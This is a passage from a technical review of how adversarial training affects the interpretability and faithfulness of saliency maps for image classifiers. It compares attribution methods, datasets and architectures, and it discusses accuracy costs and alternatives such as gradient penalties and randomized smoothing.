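With standard training, the results depended on the dataset. For simple networks, gradients scored above zero on photographs of house numbers and about as well as a random ranking on Fashion-MNIST. For ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the score was negative whenever $k$ was below 40%, meaning that a new network learned more from the pixels the map ranked lowest than from those it ranked highest. With adversarial training, gradients scored above zero on all four datasets, and larger training budgets raised the scores further. The pattern held for other network designs and for the gradient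 of the loss.

The size of the gain is uncertain because DiffROAR keeps pixels instead of removing them, so information leaked by the mask can raise the score. If the highest-ranked pixels trace the outline of a horse, the new network can recognize the horse from their positions alone. BlockMNIST does not have this problem and supports the same conclusion, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

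Kim and colleagues had already applied ROAR to CIFAR-10, along with a counterpart that removes the least important pixels, so accuracy should stay high if the map is good. They scored each map by taking the area above or below the accuracy curve and subtracting the value for a random map. Both scores rose with the strength of the training attack, except for plain gradients after ℓ2 training in the test that removes the least important pixels. Networks with better scores were also less accurate on ordinary images, so on this evidence more faithful gradients, like robustness, come with a loss of accuracy.

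Experiments by Zeng and colleagues on a ResNet18 indicate how large the effect is. They trained the robust version with an ℓ2 budget of 1.5 and averaged its gradients with SmoothGrad. The table shows accuracy after retraining on CIFAR-10 (lower is better).

| Map | 20% removed | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 92.00% | 89.27% | 87.68% | 82.17% |
| Standard network, plain gradient | 91.08% | 88.86% | 86.34% | 80.04% |
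| Standard network, SmoothGrad | 90.20% | 86.37% | 80.18% | 69.91% |
| Standard network, occlusion | 85.96% | 79.31% | 71.04% | 57.71% |
| Adversarially trained network, SmoothGrad | 88.40% | 81.45% | 74.50% | 63.74% |

The standard network's plain gradient is barely better than a random map. The adversarially trained network's map looks far better, but it is fairer to compare it with SmoothGrad on the standard network, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. With 60% of the pixels removed, averaging accounts for about half of the 12-point difference between the first two maps, and adversarial training accounts for the other half. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, adversarial training accounts for most of the difference.

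Occlusion, which covers the image one small patch at a time and records how the output changes, beat the adversarially trained network's map at every level on CIFAR-10. Occlusion may be a better way to explain a standard network, or it may have scored well because its maps consist of patches. Song and colleagues found that ROAR gives such maps better scores.

A larger training budget didn't reliably help. In *Generating Deep Networks Explanations with Robust Attribution Alignment (Supplementary Material)* (2021), Zeng, Kowsar and colleagues varied the ℓ2 budget from 1 to 2.5, and accuracy with 60% of the pixels removed stayed between 74% and 76%. For ℓ∞ training, it rose from about 77% at a budget of 8/255 to between 80% and 81% at 16/255, which was no better than SmoothGrad on the standard network. Kim and colleagues included standard training in their correlations, so the step from no attack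 to a weak one may explain part of the steady rise they saw.

### Testing the network itself

ROAD needs no retraining, so it tests the same network that the map explains. Bhusal and colleagues used it on the standard, adversarially trained and smoothed networks from their user study and stability tests. Their score is the average drop in the network's accuracy as ROAD removes more of the highest-ranked pixels, and a higher score is better.

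| Dataset and method | Standard | Adversarial | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, plain gradient | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, plain gradient | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| ImageNette, plain gradient | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Integrated Gradients | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| ImageNette, Integrated Gradients | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

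Bhusal and colleagues conclude that adversarially trained networks typically score higher, but with plain gradients they do so only on CIFAR-10, by 0.03. With Integrated Gradients, they score 0.07 higher on two of the three datasets. Switching from plain gradients to Integrated Gradients raised the score of every standard network by at least 0.10, more than adversarial training did anywhere in the table.

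All three networks classified every test image correctly before any pixels were filled in, but they may react differently to the filled-in pixels. An adversarially trained network might be largely unaffected by small errors in the filling, which would lower its score even if its map were perfect. This score doesn't subtract the result for a random map, as Kim and colleagues did, so differences of a few hundredths are weak evidence about the maps.

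### Pixels that provably suffice

A formal explanation replaces the ranking with a set of pixels and a proof that, as long as those pixels keep their values, no change to the others within a given limit can alter the prediction. The set must also be minimal, so the guarantee fails if any one pixel is removed.

The two-pixel classifier with weights (2, −1) and image (0.5, 0.5) has a margin of 0.5. With a budget of 0.2 per pixel, an attacker who controls both pixels can lower the margin by 0.6 and change the prediction. If the first pixel is fixed, the attacker can lower the margin by only 0.2, so the first pixel alone is a formal explanation. If the second is fixed, the attacker can lower it by 0.4, which still isn't enough, so the second pixel alone is also a formal explanation. An image can therefore have several formal explanations, and the one an algorithm finds depends on the order in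 which it tries the pixels. With a budget of 0.1, no attack succeeds, so the explanation is empty.

In *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) computed such sets for two MNIST networks, using software that proves properties of neural networks. For correctly classified digits, the average explanation had 177.20 of the 784 pixels after standard training and 128.22 after adversarial training, a reduction of 27.64%. These averages exclude images with an empty explanation, which made up 4% of the images for the standard network and 52.3% for the adversarially trained one. Counting them as zero pixels would make the reduction about 64%.

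This result has limited relevance to saliency maps because it compares the sizes of formal explanations, which are correct by construction for any network. A network that resists small changes to its input needs fewer fixed pixels to guarantee its answer, so explanation size is largely another measure of robustness. The comparison doesn't show whether the gradient marks the right pixels. The networks also had only two hidden layers of ten units each, because such proofs quickly require too much computation for larger ones.

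### The map explains a different classifier

Adversarial training changes the weights and therefore the function the network computes, so a clear and faithful map of the new network may not explain the ordinarily trained one. In the toy problem with one strong and a hundred weak features, the adversarially trained classifier's map shows only the strong feature. That map would be wrong as an explanation of the ordinary classifier, which relies mainly on the weak features.

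Zeng and colleagues propose using the robust network's maps to explain its standard counterpart, because these maps score better on ROAR than the standard network's own. But once the maps are made, ROAR uses only the maps and the images. The robust map gets 74.50% at 60% removal whichever network it is meant to explain, so the score can't show that it fits the standard one. It does show that the marked pixels carry a lot of information about the label. Zeng and colleagues also trained an extra branch of the standard network to imitate the robust maps, and its maps scored better still, at 67.46%. The branch scored worse when it imitated the standard network's own SmoothGrad maps, at 86.68%, which is close to random.

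The mistake could be serious in an audit. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, mention networks that detected pneumonia partly from markers specific to a hospital. If a hospital retrained such a network adversarially and the new map showed only the lungs, the map would not show that the old network ignored the markers. The hospital could rely on the new map only if it switched to the new network and accepted its lower accuracy.

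Methods that clean up the map afterwards have a related problem. SmoothGrad's average is the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the score, not of the score itself. For the score $\max(x_1, x_2)$, the plain gradient jumps from (1, 0) at the image (0.51, 0.49) to (0, 1) at (0.49, 0.51), while SmoothGrad with a noise level of 0.1 only moves from about (0.56, 0.44) to (0.44, 0.56). The smoothed map is much more stable, but at (0.51, 0.49) it gives the second pixel a weight of about 0.44, although a tiny change to that pixel does not affect the score.

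Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that SmoothGrad has this trade-off between stability and faithfulness, and support the result with experiments on six attribution methods. They also prove that the stability of an explanation depends on the robustness of the model, so a robust model gives stable explanations "for free." However, the gains in stability when saliency maps are attacked vary too much to rely on this, especially in small networks. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity Faithfulness Trade off of Gradient Based Explanations*, likewise say that smoothing methods such as Grad-CAM explain a substitute model, which leaves a gap between the explanation and the real model. Adversarial training leaves no such gap if people explain the same network they use.

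### Do robust networks rely more on the background?

A faithful map of an adversarially trained network needn't show the features its users would like, because the network may have learned to rely on something else. Moayeri and colleagues divide features into core features, which determine the label, and spurious ones, which merely tend to occur with it, such as the water behind a duck. They studied linear regression with weights $\theta$ and normally distributed data, and showed that the adversarial loss equals

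$$(1-c^2)\,\sigma_\theta^2 + \left(c\,\sigma_\theta + \varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\right)^2, \qquad c = \sqrt{2/\pi}$$

where $\sigma_\theta$ is the typical size of the prediction error and $\|\theta\|_q$ is the dual norm of the attack. The attacker makes large weights expensive, and a spurious feature can help to keep them small.

Suppose the label equals a core feature, and a spurious feature nearly always has the same value. The weights (1, 0) and (½, ½) then give almost the same predictions. Under an ℓ2 attack, the penalty depends on the Euclidean length of the weights, which is 1 for the first pair and 0.71 for the second, so training favors using both features. Under an ℓ∞ attack, the penalty depends on the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 for both pairs, so the spurious feature offers no advantage. But if the spurious feature is three times as large as the core one, the weights (0,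 ⅓) predict almost as well with a sum of only ⅓. The spurious feature then has an advantage because the attacker's changes are small relative to its size.

Moayeri and colleagues then tested twenty ResNets trained with PGD on ImageNet, half with an ℓ2 budget and half with an ℓ∞ budget. One test pastes objects onto new backgrounds, from either images of the same class or random images. The difference in accuracy between the two kinds of background shows how much a network relies on the usual background. This difference was larger than in standard networks for nine of the ten ℓ2 models and five of the ten ℓ∞ models. The ResNet50 with an ℓ2 budget of 5 lost 18.9% of its accuracy when switched to random backgrounds, compared with 9.7% for the standard ResNet50.

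In another test, networks had to tell land birds from water birds after training on images in which 95% of the birds had a matching background. Birds on the wrong background caused a larger drop in accuracy for all the ℓ2 models and for 60% of the ℓ∞ models. Only the last layer was trained for this test, so it measures what the networks' existing features offered. Robust networks also lost more accuracy than their lower starting accuracy would predict on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in unusual settings. That result is harder to interpret because the objects also appear at unusual angles.

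The evidence is fairly strong for ℓ2 training and mixed for ℓ∞ training, as the linear theory suggests. It doesn't contradict the BlockMNIST result, because the second block there carried no information about the class. Real backgrounds often do, which makes them part of the signal in the signal-and-distractor theory. Adversarial training may stop a network from reacting to useless parts of an image and still increase its use of the sky or the water. For such a network, a map that showed only the object would be less faithful than one that also showed the background.

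## When is the benefit small or missing?

Adversarial training improves interpretability most for plain gradient maps of convolutional networks that classify photographs. Someone who already uses Grad-CAM gains almost nothing from it. It also lowers accuracy by an amount that depends on the perturbation budget.

### Nine attribution methods on the same networks

Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022), in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, tested nine attribution methods on twelve ImageNet networks. Ten of the networks form five pairs, each with a standard and a PGD-trained network of the same architecture. For each pair, they drew attribution maps for 2,000 photographs that both networks classified correctly. They excluded photographs in which the object fills more than half of the image, because even a poor map would overlap an object that large.

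Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and SHAP form the gradient-based group. SHAP estimates how much each pixel adds to the output on average across many combinations of the other pixels. Grad-CAM and its predecessor CAM weight the activation grids of the last convolutional layer. The remaining four methods hide parts of the image and record how the output changes. RISE averages thousands of random masks, each weighted by the class score of the masked image. LIME hides random patches of similar pixels. Meaningful Perturbation searches for the smallest blurred area that removes the prediction, and Extremal Perturbation runs a similar search for each of several fixed sizes.

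Two of the tests compare the map with a box that a person drew around the object. In the pointing game, a map is correct if its highest-ranked pixel lies inside the box. In the stricter test, a second box is drawn around the map's bright region, and the map is correct if the overlap is more than half of the total area the two boxes cover. The table gives the percentage of correct maps, averaged over the five architectures. It omits CAM, which works on only three of them and gave nearly the same results as Grad-CAM on those three.

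| Method | Pointing game, standard | Pointing game, adversarial | Box test, standard | Box test, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 72.5 | 84.2 | 42.2 | 51.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 79.2 | 85.3 | 44.1 | 45.8 |
| SHAP | 78.6 | 85.2 | 39.3 | 45.9 |
| Grad-CAM | 85.2 | 85.5 | 62.1 | 62.5 |
| RISE | 91.8 | 91.1 | 50.9 | 62.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 90.8 | 88.6 | 60.6 | 57.5 |
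| LIME | 79.5 | 76.5 | 45.9 | 45.1 |
| Meaningful Perturbation | 72.8 | 67.5 | 33.8 | 29.4 |

Nourelahi and colleagues conclude that robust networks have better attribution maps only with gradient-based methods. Adversarial training raised the pointing-game scores of plain gradients by almost 12 points and those of Integrated Gradients and SHAP by 6 to 7. Grad-CAM's score hardly changed, and most methods that hide parts of the image scored slightly worse.

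RISE is a partial exception. Its box score rose for all five architectures, by 12 points on average, but this gain may have little to do with the networks. The researchers tuned RISE's settings for each network, and the best masks had 3 or 4 cells to a side for the adversarially trained networks but 6 or 7 for the standard ones. Coarser masks give larger, smoother bright regions, which may fit a box better.

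### If you already use Grad-CAM

On average across the ten networks, Grad-CAM and RISE ranked among the top three methods on both box-based tests and on insertion and deletion. But on AlexNet, the oldest architecture in the study, Grad-CAM had the lowest pointing-game score of any method, both with and without adversarial training.

The structure of ResNet-50 helps to explain why Grad-CAM has so little to gain. Its last convolutional layer produces grids $A_k$ with $N$ positions each. The network averages each grid and passes the averages through a single linear layer:

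$$z_c = b_c + \sum_k w_{ck}\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_{k,i} \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A_{k,i}} = \frac{w_{ck}}{N}$$

The gradient that Grad-CAM uses is therefore the same at every position and for every image, so it can't be noisy. The speckle in a plain gradient map comes from the many layers between these grids and the pixels. Adversarial training could still change the grids, but ResNet-50 scored 91.95% on the pointing game with or without adversarial training.

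Grad-CAM on a standard ResNet-50 already scores higher on this test than plain gradients on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which score 86.15%. Grad-CAM is also fast, taking 34 milliseconds per image, compared with 26 for the plain gradient and about 8,500 for RISE. For a Grad-CAM user, adversarial retraining would lower the network's accuracy by 20 percentage points without changing the score on this test.

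Adversarial training could also make Grad-CAM's maps worse. In a second comparison, Nourelahi and colleagues used 2,000 random photographs, including some that the networks misclassified. Grad-CAM's pointing-game score was lower after adversarial training for all five architectures, and the average fell from 79.5% to 76.4%. Retraining makes more sense for someone who needs pixel-level detail, which Grad-CAM's coarse maps can't show, or who wants robustness for its own sake.

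These tests assume, as the researchers acknowledge, that networks recognize an object from the object itself. If a network relies on the background instead, as Moayeri and colleagues found for many robust networks, a map that accurately reflects this would fail the test. The tests also favor coarse maps, because a box outlines an object only roughly. The results show which parts of an image the maps highlight, but not how well the maps describe the network.

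Deletion and insertion do not settle that question, because the networks differ in confidence. On the test photographs, the standard ResNet-50 had an average confidence of 0.89 in its answers, and the adversarially trained one 0.56. A network scores well on deletion if its average confidence is low while the top pixels are removed, and well on insertion if it is high while they are restored. Robust networks therefore tend to score better on deletion and worse on insertion, whatever their maps look like. With Grad-CAM on ResNet-50, adversarial training improved the deletion score from 0.115 to 0.056 and worsened the insertion score from 0.800 to 0.466. Across networks, average confidence and average deletion score had a rank correlation of 0.88. Nourelahi and colleagues advise against using either measure to compare networks whose confidence differs.

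### The price in accuracy

Even for plain gradients, the gain depends heavily on the architecture. The next table sets it beside the accuracy on ImageNet, both in percent.

| Architecture | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, adversarial | Pointing game, standard | Pointing game, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.55 | 39.83 | 76.50 | 79.85 |
| GoogLeNet | 69.78 | 50.94 | 76.40 | 85.75 |
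| MobileNet-v2 | 71.88 | 50.40 | 79.05 | 83.25 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.15 | 56.25 | 64.50 | 86.15 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.14 | 66.12 | 66.15 | 86.00 |

ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161 had the worst gradients under standard training, and each gained about 20 points from adversarial training. MobileNet-v2 gained only 4 points and lost more than 21 points of accuracy, so adversarial training would rarely be worthwhile for it. Much of the research on readable gradients uses ResNets, so its results may be more favorable than those for other convolutional networks.

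The losses here are larger than the average loss of 8.5 points that Bunzel found for ImageNet models on the robustness leaderboard. Those models are newer, and Bunzel compared them at a different budget.

The two remaining networks in the study are ResNet-50s trained with AdvProp, a method that mixes clean and adversarial images to improve ordinary accuracy. One used a single PGD step and the other used five. The single-step network reached 77.31% accuracy on ImageNet, slightly above the standard network, and its plain gradients scored 75.60% in the pointing game. It therefore got about half of the gain from full adversarial training without losing accuracy. The five-step network scored slightly lower in the pointing game, at 73.15%.

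Two of the published AdvProp figures look wrong. The five-step network reportedly kept 73.55% accuracy under attack, twice that of the network trained only on adversarial images, so the attack on it was probably ineffective. For the same network, Grad-CAM scored 58.80% in the pointing game and CAM scored 91.10%, although the two methods should give almost the same map on a ResNet-50. Neither problem directly affects the plain-gradient scores.

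### Is a small budget enough?

Training against a weaker attacker is another way to limit the loss of accuracy. In *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020) trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with several ℓ∞ budgets and attacked each version with ten PGD steps.

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Under attack at 4/255 | Under attack at 8/255 |
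|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.88% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 90.95% | 34.33% | 4.53% |
| 2/255 | 90.88% | 50.76% | 14.41% |
| 4/255 | 89.79% | 61.28% | 27.30% |
| 8/255 | 87.25% | 73.99% | 47.37% |

The network trained at 1/255 has almost no resistance to the usual attack at 8/255, yet its gradients follow the image much as those of the more robust networks do. When Aggarwal and colleagues used PGD with a budget of 32/255, the attacked images often resembled other classes, such as a frog that came to look like a deer. This happened for networks trained at every budget they tried, while the standard network's images only became noisy.

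Their evidence for readable gradients is a set of pictures. The accuracy figures probably understate how much accuracy adversarial training loses. Madry and colleagues got 95.2% from a similar wide network with standard training, so the standard network here was probably undertrained. A fully trained one would have had more accuracy to lose, even at a small perturbation budget.

In one test, researchers trained a ResNet-50 to name the species of birds in photographs, then used its heatmaps to draw a box around each bird. They compared standard training with adversarial training at budgets of 0.5, 1 and 2, for which they gave no unit or norm. The boxes were correct for 60.37% of the photographs with the standard network, 77.93% at the smallest budget and 69.93% at the largest. Accuracy in naming the species fell from 81.12% with the standard network to 78.69% at the smallest budget and 70.02%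 at the largest. The decline in both measures between the smallest and largest budgets is compatible with the regime of excessive robustness that Srinivas and colleagues describe. Finding the whole bird is also a less demanding test than matching experts' gaze, where Gong and colleagues saw almost no improvement.

A small budget also helped networks handle a new kind of image. Aggarwal and colleagues trained networks on photographs of house numbers and tested them on handwritten digits without further training. Accuracy on the digits was 53.98% after standard training, 75.99% with a budget of 1/255 and 69.25% with 8/255. This result concerns the features a network learns rather than its saliency maps, but most of the gain again came with the smallest budget.

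For ImageNet, Lunk and colleagues show that the maps of a ResNet-50 approach a sparse map as the budget decreases, while a budget of exactly zero gives a noisy map. In practice the maps can't change suddenly at zero, because training with a budget of a millionth of a brightness step would be practically the same as standard training. The benefit must therefore fade at some very small budget.

With a budget of only 1/255 on ImageNette, Bhusal and colleagues lost 25 points of clean accuracy and saw almost no gain in sparsity, though their unusually large attack steps may explain that. Overall, a small budget still seems to give much of the improvement in how the maps look and where they point. The evidence that a small budget is enough is weaker for faithfulness, since Shah and colleagues found that their retraining score kept rising with the budget. Aggarwal and colleagues didn't measure stability.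 The choice of norm matters too, because training against ℓ2 attacks didn't make maps sparser at any budget Lunk and colleagues tried.

Readable gradients also don't prove that a network is robust. *Adversarially robust segmentation models learn perceptually-aligned gradients* (2022) draws this conclusion from the small-budget results, and extends the work on readable gradients to segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel.

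### Transformers and vision-language models

Almost all of this evidence comes from convolutional networks. Many newer image models are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and use attention to combine information from them. Nourelahi and colleagues left transformers out of their comparison, and there are still few results on how adversarial training affects explanations of transformers.

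*On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (2022) compares attention maps from two transformers, DeiT-S and XCiT, with and without adversarial training against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 4/255. These maps show how strongly a layer draws on each image patch. The last block of DeiT-S produces six maps per image, one for each set of attention weights. In the standard network, these maps were mostly sparse and similar to each other. In the adversarially trained one, they covered different parts of the image and different objects, which made them much easier to interpret.

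The comparison is based on example pictures, and it uses attention maps rather than input gradients. An attention map shows where one layer takes its information from, but not how the output would change if a pixel changed. The sparser maps in this comparison were also less readable, so a high sparsity score would be a misleading sign of quality.

CLIP, the best-known vision-language model in this research, learns to match images with their captions. *CLIPAG* (2023) describes adversarial training for CLIP, in which the attacker changes an image to break the match and the model learns to restore the match. The resulting model had perceptually aligned gradients, meaning that changing an image along them adds recognizable features. According to the paper, earlier work had looked for such gradients only in models that handle images alone.

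More recent work mostly studies other properties. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that adversarial fine-tuning brings the similarity scores of CLIP and DINO, an image model trained without labels, closer to human judgments. The test is to pick which of two pictures is more like a third. The improvement appeared on unaltered images, so adversarial training helped with an ordinary task. This suggests that the models' representations also become more like human perception, though a similarity score doesn't show which pixels influence a model's output.

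Loss of accuracy remains a problem. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) found that brief adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet greatly reduces CLIP's performance on clean images. Training on adversarial images from the start preserved the model's ability to classify images without task-specific examples. This takes a lot of computation because it requires retraining a large model from scratch with an attack on every batch.

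*Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) reports that attribution methods designed for convolutional classifiers tend to produce diffuse maps when applied to CLIP, and that these maps reflect the model poorly even for clean images. The paper also presents an attack that moves the highlighted area from the object to the background, which worked on ordinary CLIP with four kinds of map, including RISE. These results show that CLIP's explanations need protection, but not whether adversarial training makes its saliency maps more stable or more faithful.

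### Skin lesions and brain scans

Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020) point out in *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* that diagnosis from medical images may depend more on small changes in texture than recognizing everyday objects does. This is a concern because adversarial training teaches networks to ignore fine texture.

They trained a ResNet-18, pretrained on ImageNet, to distinguish melanoma from two harmless kinds of skin lesion. The dataset was small for this field, with 2,400 training images and 897 test images. For adversarial training, they recommend an ℓ2 budget of about 4 for 224 × 224-pixel images, which allows a typical change of about 1% of the brightness range in every color value.

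The adversarially trained network's maps were sharper and lay mostly on the lesion. With Integrated Gradients, they also followed color variations within the lesion, a common sign of melanoma. The researchers take this as a hint that the network had learned medically relevant features. They may be right, but Integrated Gradients multiplies the gradient by the image, so when the gradient is smooth, the image's color pattern can appear in the map even if the network doesn't use it.

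Margeloiu and colleagues judged the maps by eye, on correctly classified images. Some maps highlighted hairs or dark regions, and others were still noisy. The budget strongly affected the maps, which were most coherent at 4 and 7 and showed some noise at 9, but the best value seemed to differ between images. They say the method isn't ready for practical use, and the dataset covers only one skin type.

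Fine-tuning the last layers of an adversarially trained network with ordinary training made the maps even sharper. This early result suggests that the robust first layers provide much of the benefit. If so, engineers might keep those layers and adapt the rest to the medical task.

The evidence from brain scans is better because part of it comes from artificial scans, for which the correct answer is known. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records activity at many small locations in the brain. In *Improving the Interpretability of fMRI Decoding Using Deep Neural Networks*, McClure, Moraczewski and colleagues (2023) trained models to identify the task a person was doing from these recordings. They first made artificial scans with three classes, A, B and C. Each class has one active region of its own, two that are each shared with one other class, and three shared by all classes.

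Their correct map for a class is the class's activity minus the average activity over all three classes. If an active region has the value 1, a region active only in A gets 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 in A's map. A region that A shares with B gets 1 − 2/3 = 1/3, and one active in all three classes gets 0. A region active in B and C but not in A gets −2/3, because activity there is evidence against A. They measure the quality of a saliency map by its correlation with this correct map.

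A second measure tests how well the gradient shows what would have to change to turn a scan of one class into a scan of another. For a change from A to B, the correct map is B's activity minus A's. The researchers compare this map with the gradient of B's score on a scan of A. This resembles the older observation that following a robust network's gradient adds features of the target class, but here the researchers measure the match numerically.

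Adversarial training improved the maps of both linear and nonlinear models. On real brain scans from the Human Connectome Project, it could greatly improve the maps of deep networks without reducing their accuracy. Models that predicted about equally well often had maps of very different quality, so accuracy was a poor guide to which explanation to trust.

The comparison with photographs is limited because McClure and colleagues used their own low-compute form of adversarial training and had to estimate the correct maps for real scans from the data. The results still show that the benefit can extend beyond pictures of objects. Small perturbations also suit brain activity, since every location has a continuous value and the measurements are already noisy.

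### Student activity data

Swamy (2025), in *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, tried adversarial training on a model that predicts whether a student will pass a course from weekly measures of online activity, such as the number of video clicks and the regularity of study. The data came from four open online courses and two university courses that combined online preparation with classes. The experiment tested whether explanations stay the same when the model is retrained from different random weights. Explanations for the same prediction could differ greatly among five models with almost the same accuracy.

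The first explanation method, CEM, looks for a small change to a student's features that would change the prediction. In one signal-processing course, it marked 18% of the features as important with standard training and 5% with FGSM or PGD training. Explanations also became more consistent in that course and in a geomatics course. In a course on African cities, consistency stayed about the same, and in two others the result depended on whether training used FGSM or PGD.

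Adversarial training brought no clear gain for LIME and SHAP, and it made their explanations less consistent for the linear algebra course. This course had only 214 students, and the standard model's balanced accuracy was 0.67, where guessing would give 0.5. The open course on African cities had 5,643 students and a balanced accuracy of 0.96. A small dataset may therefore explain the bad result for linear algebra, but not why LIME and SHAP showed so little improvement in the large courses.

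CEM may respond better because it works much like an attack. Both search for a small change to the input that alters the prediction, so training against attacks directly affects what CEM measures. LIME and SHAP measure the effects of larger changes, such as removing features. Similarly, on photographs, gradient-based maps improve but most methods that hide parts of the image don't. Swamy measured only how concise and consistent the explanations were, so the study doesn't show whether any became more faithful.

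### Words and table columns

Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, argues that adversarial training can make explanations less faithful for data other than images, because robust features in such data don't match the patterns people perceive. The claim is plausible, but the three papers cited for it give little direct support. Two are about attacks, one on reading-comprehension systems and the other on speech recognition, and not about how adversarial training changes explanations. The third, on engineering applications, concerns convolutional networks, where the benefit is best established.

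The stronger reason for doubt is the shape of the permitted set. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker may change every entry by up to the same amount. This suits pixels, which share a unit and range and can take any value within it. A change of a few brightness steps leaves the object recognizable, so it is usually right to train a network to give the same answer throughout the set.

Words, unlike pixel values, can't be changed by small amounts. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and an attacker can change those numbers slightly, but the result usually doesn't correspond to any word. The changes that matter in language involve whole words. Replacing "good" with "fine" may barely change a review's meaning, while inserting "not" reverses it. The distance between lists of numbers is an unreliable guide to which of these changes a model should ignore.

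Table columns have different units, and rescaling them by their standard deviations doesn't make one attack budget suitable for all of them. Suppose a bank's table contains each customer's age, with a standard deviation of 12 years, and a column that is 1 for the 10% of customers who have defaulted before and 0 for the rest, with a standard deviation of 0.3. A budget of 0.1 standard deviations lets the attacker change the age by 1.2 years and the default column by 0.03, although the default column can only be 0 or 1. Turning a 0 into a 1 would take a budget of 3.3 standard deviations, which would also let the attacker change the age by 40 years.

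Training on impossible changes may help with photographs. According to the off-manifold explanation, the maps improve because the network stops reacting to changes that don't occur. A photograph has thousands of entries, and most directions lead away from realistic images. A table with twenty columns may have few such directions to remove, in which case a larger budget would mainly make the network less sensitive to differences between real customers.

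The available results show a modest benefit for tabular data. Adversarial training made attributions sparser on both tabular datasets that Chalasani and colleagues tested, but an ordinary ℓ1 penalty did nearly as well and is simpler and faster to use.

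## Is adversarial training needed for the effect?

Adversarial training isn't needed for the effect. Networks trained without adversarial examples can also have readable input gradients if something else limits how strongly they react to small changes in the input. Researchers have done this by penalizing the input gradient, averaging predictions over noise, and restricting the network's layers. Training networks to have readable gradients also makes them somewhat harder to fool.

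### Penalizing the gradient

To a first approximation, adversarial training penalizes the size of the input gradient. Ross and Doshi-Velez added such a penalty openly, and trained on clean images only:

$$L(x,y) + \lambda\,\|\nabla_x L(x,y)\|_2^2$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Drucker and Le Cun proposed the idea in 1992 to improve accuracy on new data. Training with the penalty has to differentiate the input gradient with respect to the weights, so each batch took slightly more than twice as long as in ordinary training. Adversarial training in the same experiments took about three times as long as ordinary training.

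Judging by eye, Ross and Doshi-Velez found the penalized networks' gradients much easier to interpret than those of their adversarially trained networks. This is weak evidence about PGD, because the adversarially trained networks used single-step FGSM, with a budget of 0.3. The input gradients of these FGSM-trained networks were about as large as those of standard networks, whereas effective training against an ℓ∞ attacker should have shrunk them. The PGD method of Madry and colleagues was only months old at the time, and few networks had been trained with it.

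The penalized networks were not especially robust either. They resisted images made to fool other networks, but attacks that used their own gradients still worked.

The same experiments show that a small loss gradient isn't enough to make a network's gradients readable. Ross and Doshi-Velez also tested distillation, which trains a network on the output probabilities of an earlier one. On MNIST, the distilled network's loss gradient practically vanished, so FGSM left most images unchanged and the network seemed robust. But images made to fool other networks fooled it too, and its gradients were no more readable than a standard network's.

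Later work made the penalty far more effective. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, replacing ReLU with a smooth activation function raised accuracy under AutoAttack by roughly 23% for networks trained with a gradient penalty, but by only 1% for adversarially trained ones. This is plausibly because the penalty measures the slope only at the training image. For example, the score $100\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.01)$ has zero gradient at the input $x = 0$, so the penalty there is zero, but an attacker who can change $x$ by up to 0.1 can raise the score from 0 to 9. If $\mathrm{ReLU}(u)$ is replaced with the smooth function $0.01\log(1+e^{100u})$, the gradient at $x = 0$ becomes about 27, which the penalty does penalize. PGD with a random start can find such points even with ReLU, because it computes gradients at other points inside the box.

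With smooth activations, the penalty made networks nearly as robust as adversarial training did. Perturbations computed on either kind of network strongly resembled the input image. However, training was delicate, and performance collapsed when the learning rate was too high.

### Averaging over noise

Randomized smoothing makes a classifier robust by averaging its predictions over many noisy copies of the image. If $f$ gives the class probabilities of an ordinary network, the smoothed classifier is

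$$\hat f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\left[f(x+\xi)\right]$$

Unlike the smoothing block of Bhusal and colleagues, which blurs activations inside the network, this procedure leaves the network alone and averages its outputs. It also comes with a proof of robustness. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the two highest smoothed probabilities and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. No perturbation can change the prediction if its ℓ2 norm is below

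$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right)$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_1 = 0.9$ and $p_2 = 0.1$, the guaranteed radius is 0.64. The software has to estimate the average from random samples, so each prediction needs many passes through the network.

The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so

$$\nabla_x \hat f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_\xi\left[\nabla_x f(x+\xi)\right]$$

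SmoothGrad estimates the same kind of average, so its map describes a smoothed version of the network rather than the ordinary network itself. For someone who uses the smoothed classifier, that is the model in use, as long as SmoothGrad and the classifier use the same noise level and average the same output.

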